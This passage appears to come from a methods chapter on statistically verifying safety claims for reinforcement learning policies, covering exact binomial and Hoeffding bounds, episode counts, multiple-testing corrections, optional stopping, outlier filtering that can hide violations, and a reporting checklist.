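This is the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound. GS and colleagues chose it because the usual normal approximation is unreliable when the rate is close to zero, as it should be for a safe policy. For zero violations, the bound simplifies to 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N.

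Turned around, the formula gives the number of episodes a claim needs:

| Violation rate to rule out | Episodes needed with no violations | Episodes needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10% | 29 | 46 |
| Above 5% | 59 | 93 |
| Above 1% | 299 | 473 |
| Above 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The number of episodes needed grows quickly when the true failure rate is just below the rate to be ruled out. GS and colleagues calculate that, at 90% confidence, 45 episodes without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate above 5%. With 100 failures, it takes 2,275 episodes, even though the observed failure rate is then only 4.4%.

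These bounds require independent episodes from one unchanging policy. A deterministic policy that starts 100 times from the same position in a simulator without randomness produces the same episode 100 times, which counts as one observation. CA-MAMBA's training episodes don't meet this requirement either, because the policy changes after each one. If every test reuses a fixed set of starting positions, the result may not hold for other starting positions.

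*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a protocol that fits these requirements well. It trains each method ten times, picks one checkpoint from each run using ten episodes per evaluation, and tests that checkpoint on 1,000 separate episodes. If a policy has no unsafe episodes in 1,000, its unsafe rate is at most 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Pooling gives 10,000 episodes per method, but they come from only ten policies. Even if all 10,000 were safe, up to 26% of new training runs could produce an unsafe policy, at the same confidence level.

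### When a few episodes carry most of the cost

A limit on expected cost is harder to verify than a violation rate, because a rare episode can have a cost high enough to change the mean. The Ant that speeds for 150 steps in one episode out of ten has a true mean cost of 24. A test of ten episodes has a 35% chance of including none of these high-cost episodes, in which case the measured mean is 10 with no spread. With a standard deviation of 42, it takes about 4,800 episodes to show that this true mean of 24 is below 25.

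That figure uses a normal approximation, which is reasonable for thousands of episodes if the worst cost is only 150. GS and colleagues also calculate a bound that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality and needs only independent episodes and a known range of possible costs:

upper bound = measured mean + range × √(ln(1/δ) / (2N)),

where δ is the accepted chance of error. Their TRPO-Lagrangian Ant had a mean cost of 29.8 over 10,000 episodes, and the bound was 44.8. The margin is still 15 points because the formula allows for the possibility that a few unseen episodes cost far more than any in the test.

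A simpler argument gives a tighter bound when every test episode has zero cost. After 100 such episodes, at most about 3% of the policy's episodes have any cost. No episode can cost more than 1,000, so the mean is at most 1,000 × 0.0295, or 29.5, which is still above 25. It takes 119 zero-cost episodes to establish a mean of 25 or less while allowing for the possibility that every episode with a cost reaches the full 1,000.

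### Checking many times

A 95% bound has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance of at least one error grows with the number of bounds. With separate bounds for 20 checkpoints, calculated from independent tests, that chance is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Picking the best checkpoint and reporting its original score adds the selection bias described in the previous section.

The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error by the number of checks. With 20 checkpoints, each check is allowed an error of 0.25% instead of 5%, and ruling out a violation rate above 5% takes 117 clean episodes per checkpoint instead of 59. GS and colleagues apply this correction across nine combinations of sensor and motor noise. A claim that a team stayed within its limit *throughout* training also requires the correction, because a failure at any checkpoint makes the claim false. The tests still don't cover the policies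 between checkpoints.

Adding episodes until a policy passes is another form of repeated checking. GS and colleagues suggest saving time by continuing a test only while a pass still looks possible. Under their 90% standard, a policy passes with no failures in 45 episodes, at most one in 77 or at most two in 105. If the tester stops at the first pass, a policy whose true failure rate is exactly 5%, the limit of what the test should accept, has about an 18% chance of passing by the third check, not the intended 10%. Fixing the number of episodes in advance or using a test designed for repeated checks avoids this.

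### Removing outliers

The plots in OmniSafe's case study omit points more than three standard deviations from the mean. Safety costs often aren't normally distributed, so this omission can matter more than it would for normal data, where it removes only about one point in 370.

Suppose 97 of an Ant policy's 100 episodes have a cost of 10 and the other three have a cost of 600. The mean is 27.7, so the policy fails the limit of 25. The standard deviation is about 101, so the filter removes every episode with a cost above roughly 330. The remaining 97 episodes have a mean of 10 and no violations, so the policy now passes.

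The problem gets worse as violations get rarer. If every episode has either a low or a high cost, and fewer than one in ten has the high cost, the filter removes all the high-cost episodes, however high that cost is. OmniSafe's filter may make the plots easier to read, and the case study doesn't use those plots to certify a policy.

Some summaries of runs have the same weakness. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarter of runs before averaging. This is useful for comparing rewards because a single lucky run can't decide the result. With costs, however, three out of twelve runs could speed at every step without changing the reported figure. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* also uses the interquartile mean, but adds the largest violation and the safety rate of the worst run.

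### A reporting checklist

- **The claim.** State whether it concerns one policy, the average run or the share of runs that comply, and which cost figure the limit applies to. MACPO's 23.6 is below 25, but the upper bound is 33.7 for the average run and 43.8 for a new one.
- **Every run.** List each run's final cost and the number of runs within the limit. A mean of 4.0 can hide a run at 11.
- **Enough runs.** Use at least ten for a claim about a method, and more if the mean is close to the limit. Ten compliant runs out of ten still allow a failure rate of 26%.
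- **Fresh test episodes.** Freeze the policy and fix the number of episodes beforehand. Plan for at least 59 per policy to rule out a violation rate above 5%, or 299 for 1%.
- **Counts and tails.** Give the number of violations and the number of episodes for each run, with the exact bound, plus the highest episode cost. Ten clean episodes are compatible with a violation rate of 26%.
- **Number of checks.** Report how many checkpoints, tasks and settings the researchers tested, and correct the bounds for them.
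- **No deletions.** Calculate every compliance figure from all runs and episodes. If a plot leaves points out, state how many and how large they were.
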